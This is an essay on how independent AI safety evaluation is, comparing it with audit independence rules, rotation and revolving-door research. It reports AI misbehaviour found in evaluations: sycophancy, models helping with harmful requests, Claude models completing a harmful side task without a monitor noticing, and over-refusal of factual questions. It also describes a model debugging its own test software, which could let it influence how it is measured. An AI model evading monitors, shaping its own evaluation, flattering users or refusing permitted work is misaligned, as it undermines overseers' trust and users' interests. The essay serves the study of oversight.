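No published survey gives a sound estimate of how many safety staff at leading AI companies keep quiet about their concerns, or of how strongly they identify with their employers. Mousicos (2026) reports in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* that 82 per cent of AI workers polled by Movchan Agency said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 per cent said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent said they feared losing equity.

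The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count towards the 82 per cent. "AI workers" is a much broader group than safety staff at the companies building the most capable models.

Even a better question would not help much if few people answered it. Suppose a tenth of a company's staff replied and 82 per cent of them said they had kept quiet. The true share among all staff could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply had spoken up, to 98 per cent, if they had all kept quiet. Such a low response rate is realistic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that about a tenth of those asked responded to a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that polls AI researchers about the future. The median answer put the chance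 of human extinction or similarly severe, permanent harm at 10 per cent, but the people who replied may have been unusually worried, or unusually keen to show that they were not worried.

Interviews have found plenty of concern but can't measure how common it is. Employees of the consultancy Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including staff at four leading developers, for a report to the American government. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, many of those who shared concerns expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they went public. This fear differs from the fear of losing money, and it may be strongest in people who believe their presence makes the company safer.

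AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, has designed a more relevant survey with Coventry University. It asks staff at six leading developers what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns, and AIWI says it will publish a report. Participants don't have to name their employer. AIWI tries to exclude impostors by asking about details only insiders should know, but anonymity makes it hard to tell what share of each company's staff replied, or whether the safety teams did.

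A company could calculate that easily, because it has a list of its employees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published rules, singles out xAI for mentioning employee surveys at all. But the example in xAI's framework asks staff for forecasts about AI progress, not whether they feel free to object. Staff might not answer that second question honestly if their employer asked it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may censor themselves when a release or a rise in the company's value rewards everyone who works there, and recommends anonymous surveys and private interviews to help them speak candidly.

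## Assessing a model one helped to build

A safety researcher with no loyalty to her employer can still be a poor judge of its model if she built part of it. She knows how her safety measure should work, so she tends to check that it works that way. An attack that didn't occur to her when she designed the measure probably won't occur to her when she tests it. She may also have spent months on it and told her colleagues that it works. Accountants call this a self-review threat, and buying back all the company shares that safety staff own would not reduce it.

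### From training to release

Suppose a company has a model that could help people break into computer networks, and it asks one team to make the model refuse. The team decides that the model may explain a known software flaw but should not write working attack code. Months later, the team uses the same rules to judge whether the model has failed, so if it overlooked a kind of danger when it wrote them, its test results won't show it.

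Next, the team trains the model on examples of good refusals, tests it, and adds more examples wherever it fails. After ten rounds, the model does very well on the requests the team thought of, but its scores on them show much less about how it will handle other requests.

The team then has to choose a test for the system card. For instance, it could let a simulated attacker try once or fifty times, and allow or forbid follow-up questions. Suppose five designs are defensible, each has a 20 per cent chance of passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. If the model is unsafe, a team that tries all five has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one pass. That pass can end up in the system card without anyone cheating, because the team will look harder for faults in the designs that the model failed.

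During testing, some runs crash and the grading software marks some harmless answers as harmful, so someone also has to decide which runs to repeat and which marks to overturn.

Suppose a model writes usable attack code in 6 of 200 attempts. An outsider would probably report a failure rate of 3 per cent. The person who designed the safety measure may see six odd cases with a cause she understands and can fix next week. If she also drafts that part of the system card, readers will see her interpretation and one figure, but not the choices behind them. In a normal audit, the client prepares the accounts and someone else checks them, but here the same team has built the safety measure and assessed it.

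### What Anthropic's risk reports show

Companies usually write system cards in the first person plural. A reader learns that "we" trained the model and "we" tested it, but can't tell whether the same people did both. In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reports are easier to examine because METR has reviewed several of them and described what it saw.

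Anthropic trained the models and wrote the arguments in its February and August reports, and METR reviewed those arguments afterwards. For the February report, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, METR (2026) received an unredacted version and other materials, and thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. For the August report's section on misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, the reviewers had only the company's internal report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call this work relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A reviewer who sees only the author's document can find weak reasoning in it, but is unlikely to find a result that the author left out.

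These reviews treat Anthropic as a single author, so they don't help a reader distinguish the people who trained a model from those who judged it. But the overlap in co-founder Sam McCandlish's roles is public. He is Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, which puts him in charge of the company's safety framework. He wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that he also leads much of its safety work. When he approves a risk report, he may therefore be judging measures that his own staff designed. This fits the accountants' definition of self-review, though it isn't evidence that he judges them unfairly.

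The February risk report on automated research relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's own staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cited earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In one 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when they had taken 19 per cent longer. Today's tools are much better, but that doesn't necessarily stop people from misjudging their own work. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work involved. The updated review took into account the changes Anthropic planned to make to the report.

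The August report discussed this acceleration directly, so we can compare a developer's reading of its own results with an outsider's. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the public AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded twofold.

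METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

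The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial when the uncertainty is so large. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's own estimate for October, which was about 2, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Still, an author who has to put an uncertain number on one side of a line can favor a side without misstating the number. Anthropic put this one on the side that made its models look further from the threshold. It also had a reason to favor the other side, because it was about to sell shares and might have liked investors to hear that its research had doubled in speed. The episode shows that an outsider can interpret the same figures differently, but it doesn't show why Anthropic interpreted them as it did.

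### Audit firms that also sold advice

Auditing has a longer record of people checking their own firm's work. In 2001, American companies began to publish what they paid their auditors for non-audit services, which let researchers compare those fees with the quality of the accounts.

*The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, by Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson (2002), found signs of earnings management at companies that bought relatively more nonaudit services from their auditors. These companies made larger discretionary accruals, the accounting adjustments over which managers have most control, and were more likely to meet or narrowly beat earnings forecasts. *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, by Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew (2003), disputed the result. It adjusted the accruals for each company's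 financial performance and found no systematic evidence that auditors had compromised their independence.

Another test of independence is whether an auditor will warn that a struggling client may go out of business. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no significant link between such warnings and the fees clients paid their auditors for other services. They thought auditors stayed honest because they feared lawsuits and the loss of their reputation.

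*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz, 2004) offers the most useful comparison for self-review. It compares the fees paid to auditors from 1995 to 2000 by companies that had to correct their published accounts with those paid by similar companies that did not. If self-review damages audits, corrections should be more common where the auditor had designed the client's financial systems or done its internal audit. The study found no significant link for either service, though it did find one for a mixed group of unspecified services. Tax work was associated with fewer corrections, perhaps because it taught auditors something useful about the client.

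In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress barred audit firms from designing financial systems or doing internal audit work for clients they audited. In 2014, the European Union went further for banks, insurers and listed companies. It banned a longer list of services and capped fees for the permitted ones at 70 per cent of the average audit fee over three years. It also barred a firm from auditing a client if the firm had designed the client's financial systems or controls in the financial year before the first one to be audited.

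Kinney and his colleagues' result gives good reason to doubt that self-review has large effects in auditing, but it doesn't rule them out. A company corrects its accounts only after someone finds an error, and an auditor who overlooks faults in a system he designed will find fewer errors. Companies also chose which services to buy, so those that hired their auditor to design a system may have been better run to begin with. The bans on such work rest more on how it looks, and on the reasoning for why self-review is a threat, than on proof of harm.

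Audit firms could at least assign different employees to design a system and to audit it. An AI developer that has one small team both build and assess a model lacks that protection, so the mixed results from auditing may understate the developer's independence problem.

### The internal auditors' twelve months

Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, an internal auditor's objectivity is presumed to be impaired if she gives assurance on an activity for which she was responsible in the previous 12 months. If she only advised on the activity, the head of internal audit must instead confirm that the advice doesn't impair objectivity and choose staff for the audit accordingly.

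The head of internal audit sometimes also runs another department, such as compliance. The company then has to get assurance on that department from someone else, such as an outside firm that reports to the board. An AI company could do the same when the officer who approves its risk reports also leads its safety work.

A twelve-month waiting period may be too short. Suppose a researcher designs a method of refusal training in January, moves to the review team in February and waits a year before she reviews anything related to it. By then, the company may have released several new models, all trained with versions of her method. If she had given up responsibility for the method on time, she would satisfy the rule but still be judging her own idea. A better rule would bar her from reviewing the method in any model for as long as the company uses it.

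### What builders know

A company could go further and forbid anyone who helped to build a model from testing it, but it would lose a valuable way to fix failures early. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how developers test models throughout training, not only before launch, so that they can fix weaknesses early. A builder who finds a failure during training can change the training the next day. If an outside tester reports the same failure after training has ended, the company has to choose between delaying the launch and patching the model.

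People who helped build a model also know where to look for problems. A model may refuse a dangerous request but agree after several follow-up questions. The person who chose its training examples knows to test for this because few of them included follow-up questions. Outsiders often have to learn such things from the people they are checking. METR, for example, worked most closely with the two Anthropic researchers it believed knew the most there about measuring how far AI speeds up research. They collected data for METR, did some of the analysis and commented on its work. As METR received more detail, it changed its mind several times about what might slow Anthropic's progress.

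The defence is weaker for tests that have already fed back into training, because the model can learn to pass those tests without improving as much on new requests. Suppose a team writes 200 scenarios and the model fails 40 per cent of them. The team trains the model on half the scenarios and sets the rest aside. The model then fails 5 per cent of the scenarios it trained on and 25 per cent of the rest. The 25 per cent is a much better guide to how the model will handle new requests. If the team had trained on all 200 scenarios, it would have only the 5 per cent to report.

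Builders need to run tests during training, but they don't need to control the final test. Another team can write scenarios that the builders never see, then use them once, shortly before release. The builders can then explain the results and correct mistakes in the grading, as long as someone records each correction and who asked for it.

### Splitting the work in part

Audit firms have also tried partial separation. In 2020 Britain's audit regulator asked the four largest accounting firms to run their audit practices separately from their consulting businesses by 2024, without breaking the firms up.

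AI developers already have internal red teams, which try to get past a model's safeguards. Google DeepMind uses specialist red teams alongside automated tests. A red team has better incentives than a builder because it succeeds by finding failures. But it can end up reviewing its own work. Members who break a safeguard are the obvious people to ask how to repair it, and once they have helped, they have a stake in the repair's success. The builders may also keep the power to decide which of the red team's attacks are realistic enough to count.

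Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team has the broader task of looking for ways the company's safety methods and tests could fail. Evan Hubinger, who leads the team, announced it in January 2024. In October 2025, Anthropic published its first sabotage risk report with two reviews, one by this team and one by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both redacted and unredacted drafts. Publishing the two reviews together lets readers compare what the insiders and outsiders noticed. A few years of paired reviews would also give a rough measure of how often internal reviewers miss problems that outsiders raise, which the company needs to know.

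Having a separate team assess the model reduces the risk that people will grade their own work, but the team's members still work for the same company and may own shares in it.

Written dissent is the easiest safeguard to adopt. A tester who disagrees with the team's conclusion writes down why, and the executives receive her note unedited along with the report. This preserves disagreements that tend to disappear in drafting. If a tester thinks the model fails 3 per cent of the time and the designer thinks 0.5 per cent, they might settle on "about 1 per cent" in a joint draft, a figure neither of them believes. But dissent can only preserve a doubt that somebody already has, so it does not help in the worst cases of self-review, where the whole team has the same blind spot.

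### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on August 27. This is the closest thing so far to a comparison between a developer's judgment of its own model and a rival's. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some external safety filters so that the other could run its tests.

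Neither company simply praised its own models. In their summary, Bowman and colleagues rate o3 and o4-mini as at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models, but they later describe o4-mini as worse on many measures, including cooperation with harmful requests. They found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than they expected to help simulated users with obviously harmful requests. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's in a test of carrying out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing.

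Anthropic attributed most of that last difference to its own testing software, which put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. OpenAI (2025) also reported some results that favoured Anthropic. Claude was slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse at resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. In one of those safeguard tests, Claude matched o3 once OpenAI allowed for errors by the automated grader. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time.

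The exchange also shows that the model a test was developed on can affect the test's results. Anthropic had built some of its test software for Claude, and the software made OpenAI's models use tools in an unfamiliar format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 per cent of conversations, and Bowman and colleagues think the format was almost certainly the reason. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions was biased against its own models, because human testers had found the prompts by attacking those models. OpenAI then replayed the prompts to Claude, which might have had different weaknesses. A developer's tests can therefore make its own model look either better or worse than a rival's, even when everyone involved is honest.

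Both companies warned against precise comparisons for this reason. But a better exchange could measure how much each company favours its own model. Suppose companies A and B give both models the same test and separately grade the answers for safety, with these invented scores out of 100.

| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Graded by A | 80 | 70 |
| Graded by B | 68 | 74 |

A puts its own model 10 points ahead, and B puts A's model 6 points behind. If one model is really safer, that affects both comparisons equally, and if one company is a stricter grader, it is stricter with both models. Subtracting one comparison from the other removes both effects:

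(80 − 70) − (68 − 74) = 16.

The two companies' home advantages total 16 points, an average of 8 each. To show that bias caused this, the companies would still have to rule out differences in their tools, perhaps by both grading the same written answers without knowing which model produced them.

In the actual exchange, each company used its own tests, so nobody can do this calculation. The stakes also differed from those of a release decision because all the models were already public, so reporting a danger could not delay a launch. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out and could point to improvements. Each company also knew the other was about to publish findings about its models, which gave both a reason to be fair and perhaps to be polite.

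OpenAI also thought the exchange was useful because some of Anthropic's tests covered behaviour that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing. Anthropic thought no single team could explore every worthwhile test. That is good evidence that builders miss things, whether or not they are biased. But Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of their safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and need expertise in unfamiliar models. Relations between competitors can also be fragile. Techzine reported that Anthropic soon revoked OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use, though both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the exchange.

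### Models that grade models

A Claude model graded most of the conversations in Anthropic's half of the exchange. Another Claude model had invented the situations in those conversations and played the user, because human testers could not have written thousands of long conversations. Developers now rely on models in this way throughout their safety testing, so part of a model's assessment may come from a closely related model or from the model itself.

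Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff, under time pressure, had used the model to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such a role to influence how its own abilities are measured.

Two models from one company may share training data and methods, so one used to judge the other may share its mistakes, even without anything like loyalty. Suppose a model sometimes gives dangerous advice in a form that looks harmless, and two automated judges each miss 20 per cent of these answers. If the judges' mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent of the answers get past both, but if they miss the same answers, 20 per cent get through, and the second judge increases confidence in the check without catching anything more.

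Kumari reports that Anthropic warned in November 2026 that automated judges may prefer models from their own developer. They may also favour longer answers, or pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. In August, Anthropic had introduced a test of how well models judge proposals for safety research, and the model it tested agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the researchers agreed with one another.

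In the 2025 exchange, Anthropic hid each model's name from the judge, except in rare cases where a model identified itself in its answers. This sensible precaution prevents the judge from responding to a label. But a judge might still give higher marks to a familiar style, and hiding names does not correct mistakes that the judge and the model share.

The problem arises in the R&D Automation Index, a figure Anthropic published in September 2026 that outsiders want to use as a warning. The company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude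 then studied how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

A judge biased in Claude's favour would give it too much credit for research, which would raise the index and make the danger look greater than it is. This effect is unusual, because a judge that is too generous about safety makes a model look less dangerous than it is. A developer worried only about false reassurance might accept an index that was too high, but a regulator deciding whether progress had passed some limit would need to know about the bias.

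The February figure, less than 1 per cent, limits how often the rater could have mistaken human-led tasks for work led by Claude that month. If it had always made this mistake on 10 per cent of ordinary human-led tasks, the February figure would have been about 10 per cent even if Claude had led nothing. So if Anthropic rated both months in the same way, a constant error rate can't explain the rise. The rise could still have come from the rater making this mistake more often as Claude's work became more polished.

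People can check Claude's ratings by rating a random sample of tasks themselves, without seeing the ratings Claude gave. They should do the same for safety tests, including answers that the automated judge passed. If they examine a random 300 of those and find none dangerous, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the answers the judge passes are dangerous. They could not estimate this from flagged answers alone. Anthropic's monitoring of its research agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a person.

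*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to have outside evaluators monitor the index and the company's other measurements. They could start by rating a few hundred of the 15,000 tasks by hand, together with Anthropic staff who did the work and others who did not.

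## Rotation, cooling-off periods and secondments

Even if separate teams build and assess a model, the assessors will get to know the builders, and some may hope to work with them. Auditors limit such ties by controlling how long people stay in a job and where they go next.

Rotation takes someone off a job after a fixed time. It mainly reduces the familiarity threat, since an auditor who has dealt with the same managers for years may trust them too much. A cooling-off period makes someone wait between judging a company and working for it. It reduces the self-interest threat, because a tester who hopes for a job has a reason to please her future employer. It also limits her influence over former colleagues who later audit her. A secondment lends someone to another organisation for a limited time. It can teach an outsider how a company works or expose an insider to different opinions, but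 accountants treat it as a source of threats rather than a safeguard.

### How long auditors must stay away

The international code that ACCA reproduces sets fixed periods for audits of listed companies, banks and other organisations in which the public has a large stake. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the SEC's rules set stricter limits for the most senior partners.

| Situation | International code | American rules |
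|---|---|---|
| Partner who leads the audit | 7 years on, 5 off | 5 years on, 5 off |
| Partner who reviews the audit's quality | 7 years on, 3 off | 5 years on, 5 off |
| Other key partners | 7 years on, 2 off | 7 years on, 2 off |
| Auditor takes a senior finance job at the client | A key partner must wait until the client has published audited accounts that cover at least 12 months and that she did not help audit | The firm can't audit the client if she worked on its audit in the year before the current audit began |

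The code makes rotation hard to evade. A lead partner who serves four years and takes three off can serve only three more, because such a short break doesn't restart the count. Changing firms doesn't restart it either. During her time off, she can't advise the audit team or the client on the audit, though she can discuss her own final year's work with the team. She also can't have frequent dealings with the client's senior managers.

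An auditor must also tell her firm when she starts negotiating for a job with a client. Under the code, a self-interest threat exists as soon as she knows she might join the client, so the firm may have to take her off the audit long before she resigns.

Audit firms can lend staff to an audit client only for a short time. The client must direct the loaned staff, who can't take on management responsibilities. According to ACCA's text, safeguards are often unavailable if a loan brings the firm too close to the views and interests of the client's managers.

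### Whether long relationships produce worse audits

Several American studies found that audits were worst in the early years of an audit firm's relationship with a company, although they should get worse over time if familiarity makes auditors lenient. In *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (2002), Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds compared companies whose audit firm had served them for two or three years, four to eight years, or at least nine years. Compared with the middle group, accounts were less reliable in the short relationships and no less reliable in the longest. In *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004), Carcello and Nagy also found more fraud in an audit firm's first three years with a company.

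These studies can't show that inexperience causes bad audits, because companies and auditors choose when to stop working together. A company with something to hide may look for a new audit firm. Auditors also drop clients they distrust, so the relationships that last nine years are probably the ones with the least trouble.

Both studies also measured how long a company had kept the same audit firm rather than the same partner, although friendships form between individuals. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) examined individual partners in Australia in 1995, when partners did not have to rotate. Those who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail. The study found no such decline in audit quality when it was measured by clients' discretionary accounting adjustments, another common measure.

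### What happens when rotation is compulsory

Compulsory rotation allows a better test because the rules fix when an auditor leaves. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) studies China, where partners must rotate after five years. It uses unusual data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts before publication. Adjustments were significantly more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

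The increase in the new partner's first year supports the usual argument for fresh eyes. The increase in the outgoing partner's last year suggests that partners also become more careful when they know a successor will soon read their files. More adjustments don't necessarily mean better audits, since a company might submit worse drafts around a handover, but this is unlikely to happen by coincidence in both years.

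An AI company could try to get both benefits by having each new reviewer re-examine her predecessor's last decision. The predecessor would have to know this in advance, and the new reviewer would have to be free to disagree.

Italy has required listed companies to change their whole audit firm since the 1970s. For most of that time, a firm served three-year terms and could be reappointed twice, for a maximum of nine years. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, found that auditors were most conservative in the last of the three terms. By then they knew the client well and could no longer win reappointment by pleasing it, and the study can't fully separate the effects of the two.

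Changing audit firms is expensive. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), by Cameran, Francis and colleagues, found that new auditors in Italy worked about 17 per cent more hours than normal in their first year but charged about 16 per cent less, presumably to win the client. Later fees more than made up for the discount. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

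American audit partners rotate within the same firm, and the effects seem small. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, found no change in how often accounts were misstated, but companies discovered and announced more past errors after a new partner arrived. Gipper, Hail and Leuz used much fuller data from the American audit regulator in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021). They found no evidence that audits got worse during a partner's five-year term, and little sign of a benefit from the change. They think firms work hard to prevent disruption when a partner leaves.

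The five-year limit may still be useful. It may end relationships before they do much harm, in which case a study of partners who all obey the limit would find nothing wrong.

### Rotation and scepticism in the laboratory

Experiments can vary the length of a relationship without waiting years. In *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements* (2001), Dopuch, King and Schwartz had participants play auditors and managers under different rules. Auditors who had to rotate were less willing to issue reports biased in the manager's favour. Rotation reduced what an auditor could earn by keeping a manager happy, so the result supports the economic account of bias at least as well as the psychological one.

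*The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers on Audit Quality* (Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey, 2015) reports an experiment on whether rotation and scepticism work well together. Participants again played auditors and managers for money. Some auditors kept the same manager while others rotated. The researchers asked some auditors to judge how honest the manager was likely to be, and others to judge how dishonest. Rotation led to more thorough audits when auditors were judging honesty, but tended to make audits less thorough when they were judging dishonesty.

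The result is a reason to test remedies together before combining them. An AI company that tells its reviewers to be suspicious and also replaces them every year can't assume that the benefits will add up. But the result may not apply to AI companies, because the participants made simple choices with small sums at stake and didn't have to learn how a complicated model worked.

### Fresh eyes and lost knowledge

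Most of these results fit a simple trade-off. With time in the role, a reviewer learns where to look and finds more problems, but she may also excuse more of what she finds. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine.

| Year in post | Serious problems she finds | Share of those she reports | Serious problems reported | Yearly average if she leaves at the end of this year |
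|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 75% | 92% | 69% | 63% |
| 3 | 80% | 88% | 70% | 65% |
| 4 | 80% | 84% | 67% | 66% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 66% |
| 6 | 80% | 76% | 61% | 65% |
| 7 | 80% | 72% | 58% | 64% |

One-year terms are the worst here because the reviewer leaves just as she learns the job. Any limit from three to six years gives almost the same result, so a study comparing two limits in that range would probably find no difference.

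A good handover matters more than the exact term limit. If notes and a few weeks' overlap let a new reviewer find 70 per cent of the problems in her first year instead of 60, one-year terms do only about two percentage points worse than the best limit, rather than nine.

### Auditors who join their clients

Auditors at Arthur Andersen helped Waste Management hide accounting data. According to the SEC, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer at Waste Management before 1997 had once worked as an auditor at Andersen. An auditor there had to question a former Andersen auditor who may have trained him and who knew how his firm planned its tests.

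Studies of such moves have found mixed results. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found larger unexplained accounting adjustments at companies that employed a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director. *Audit Quality and Executive Officers' Affiliations with CPA Firms* (Lennox, 2005) found that companies whose executives had ties to the audit firm received clean audit opinions more often. But *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality* (Geiger, North and O'Connell, 2005) found no evidence of worse accounts around the time companies hired former auditors.

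In *Former Audit Partners on the Audit Committee and Internal Control Deficiencies*, Naiker and Sharma (2009) found that companies with former audit partners on their audit committees had fewer weaknesses in their internal controls, even when the partner came from the company's own audit firm. Former auditors may improve these controls, or well-run companies may simply be more likely to appoint experienced auditors. Either way, the result does not support a long ban on these appointments.

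All these studies concern what happens after the move. The hope of a job can also affect judgment before it, and there is better evidence of this from credit-rating agencies. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that, before leaving, analysts who went to work for companies they had rated gave those companies more favourable ratings than other agencies did. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that analysts who moved to investment banks had generally issued more accurate ratings than their colleagues, except on securities that their future employers had underwritten.

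An evaluator who hopes to join an AI developer has a reason to show that she is good at finding dangers in models, but also a reason to go easy on that developer. A sensible rule would let her apply for such a job but take her off the developer's models as soon as the two begin discussing one.

### Inspectors who live beside the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually in pairs and normally for no more than seven years. The NRC pays them, so they are more independent than safety staff at an AI company. But they face a similar familiarity threat because they work at the plant every day and see the operator's employees far more often than they see their own managers.

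In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force concluded that the agency had missed several warnings. Inspectors knew that rust and boric acid deposits were clogging filters and air coolers in the reactor building, but they didn't recognise what these signs meant together.

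The task force mostly recommended ways to improve knowledge, such as better training on corrosion and better use of experience from other plants, along with minimum staffing levels for resident inspectors. Its findings show that daily access and a limit on a resident's stay won't help much if she doesn't understand what she sees. A single failure can't show whether seven years is the right limit, because it offers no comparison with plants that had longer or shorter postings.

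### OpenAI's one-year terms

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and advises the company's leaders on model releases. Under the company's original framework, the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) objected that yearly rotation gave the group little chance to build institutional memory. He contrasted these terms with the staggered 14-year terms of the Federal Reserve's leaders.

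The terms still last one year in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, but the company's leaders may reappoint members to keep their knowledge and experience. The leaders also appoint the chair, a role that OpenAI expects to rotate. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still referred readers to these arrangements. The arrangements may change soon, because OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

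Reappointment partly answers Caputo's objection, since a member could serve for many years. But it also means the terms don't guarantee rotation, and it adds an intimidation threat, because a member who wants to stay must each year satisfy the leaders she advises. An audit partner's limit, by contrast, applies whether or not the client is pleased.

The Italian results suggest a better design. If auditors there were strictest in their last term because they could not be reappointed, OpenAI could appoint members for a single term of perhaps three or four years and replace a third or a quarter of them each year. Members would not need to please leaders to be reappointed, and the group would always include people who remembered earlier decisions. Leaders could still put pressure on members if they could dismiss them early.

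A company can also lose knowledge without a rotation rule. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested models for severe risks, and moved senior members to other teams. OpenAI denied this and said research leaders for each type of risk still reported to its head of safety. The same report said the safety leader Johannes Heidecke and two other senior figures had recently left.

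Such departures help independence in one way. The international code notes that a familiarity threat shrinks when the manager an auditor knows well leaves the client. Similarly, a reviewer whose friends have all left the company has fewer personal reasons to be lenient, though she may have nobody to ask why the company accepted a risk last year.

### Movement between developers, evaluators and governments

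The people who could review AI models from outside have often worked at AI companies. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR. In 2024, he became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined its British counterpart. Elizabeth Kelly, who had directed the US institute, went the other way and joined Anthropic in 2025.

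Governments needed people who understood the most capable models, and few people had learned about them outside AI companies. None of these moves is evidence of bias, but an informed outsider could reasonably ask how an official would judge her former colleagues or the company she might join next.

American officials already face cooling-off periods. Under federal ethics rules, for a year after leaving an employer, an official should normally stay out of any matter to which that employer is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. Her agency can still authorise her to take part. A separate criminal law bars her from working on matters that affect her own financial interests, so shares in a developer can disqualify her long after the year ends. When senior officials leave, they generally can't lobby their old agency for a year.

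The European Union has a broader rule for the scientific panel that advises on its AI Act. The panel's experts must be independent of every provider of AI models, which also excludes someone who works for one provider and would assess a rival.

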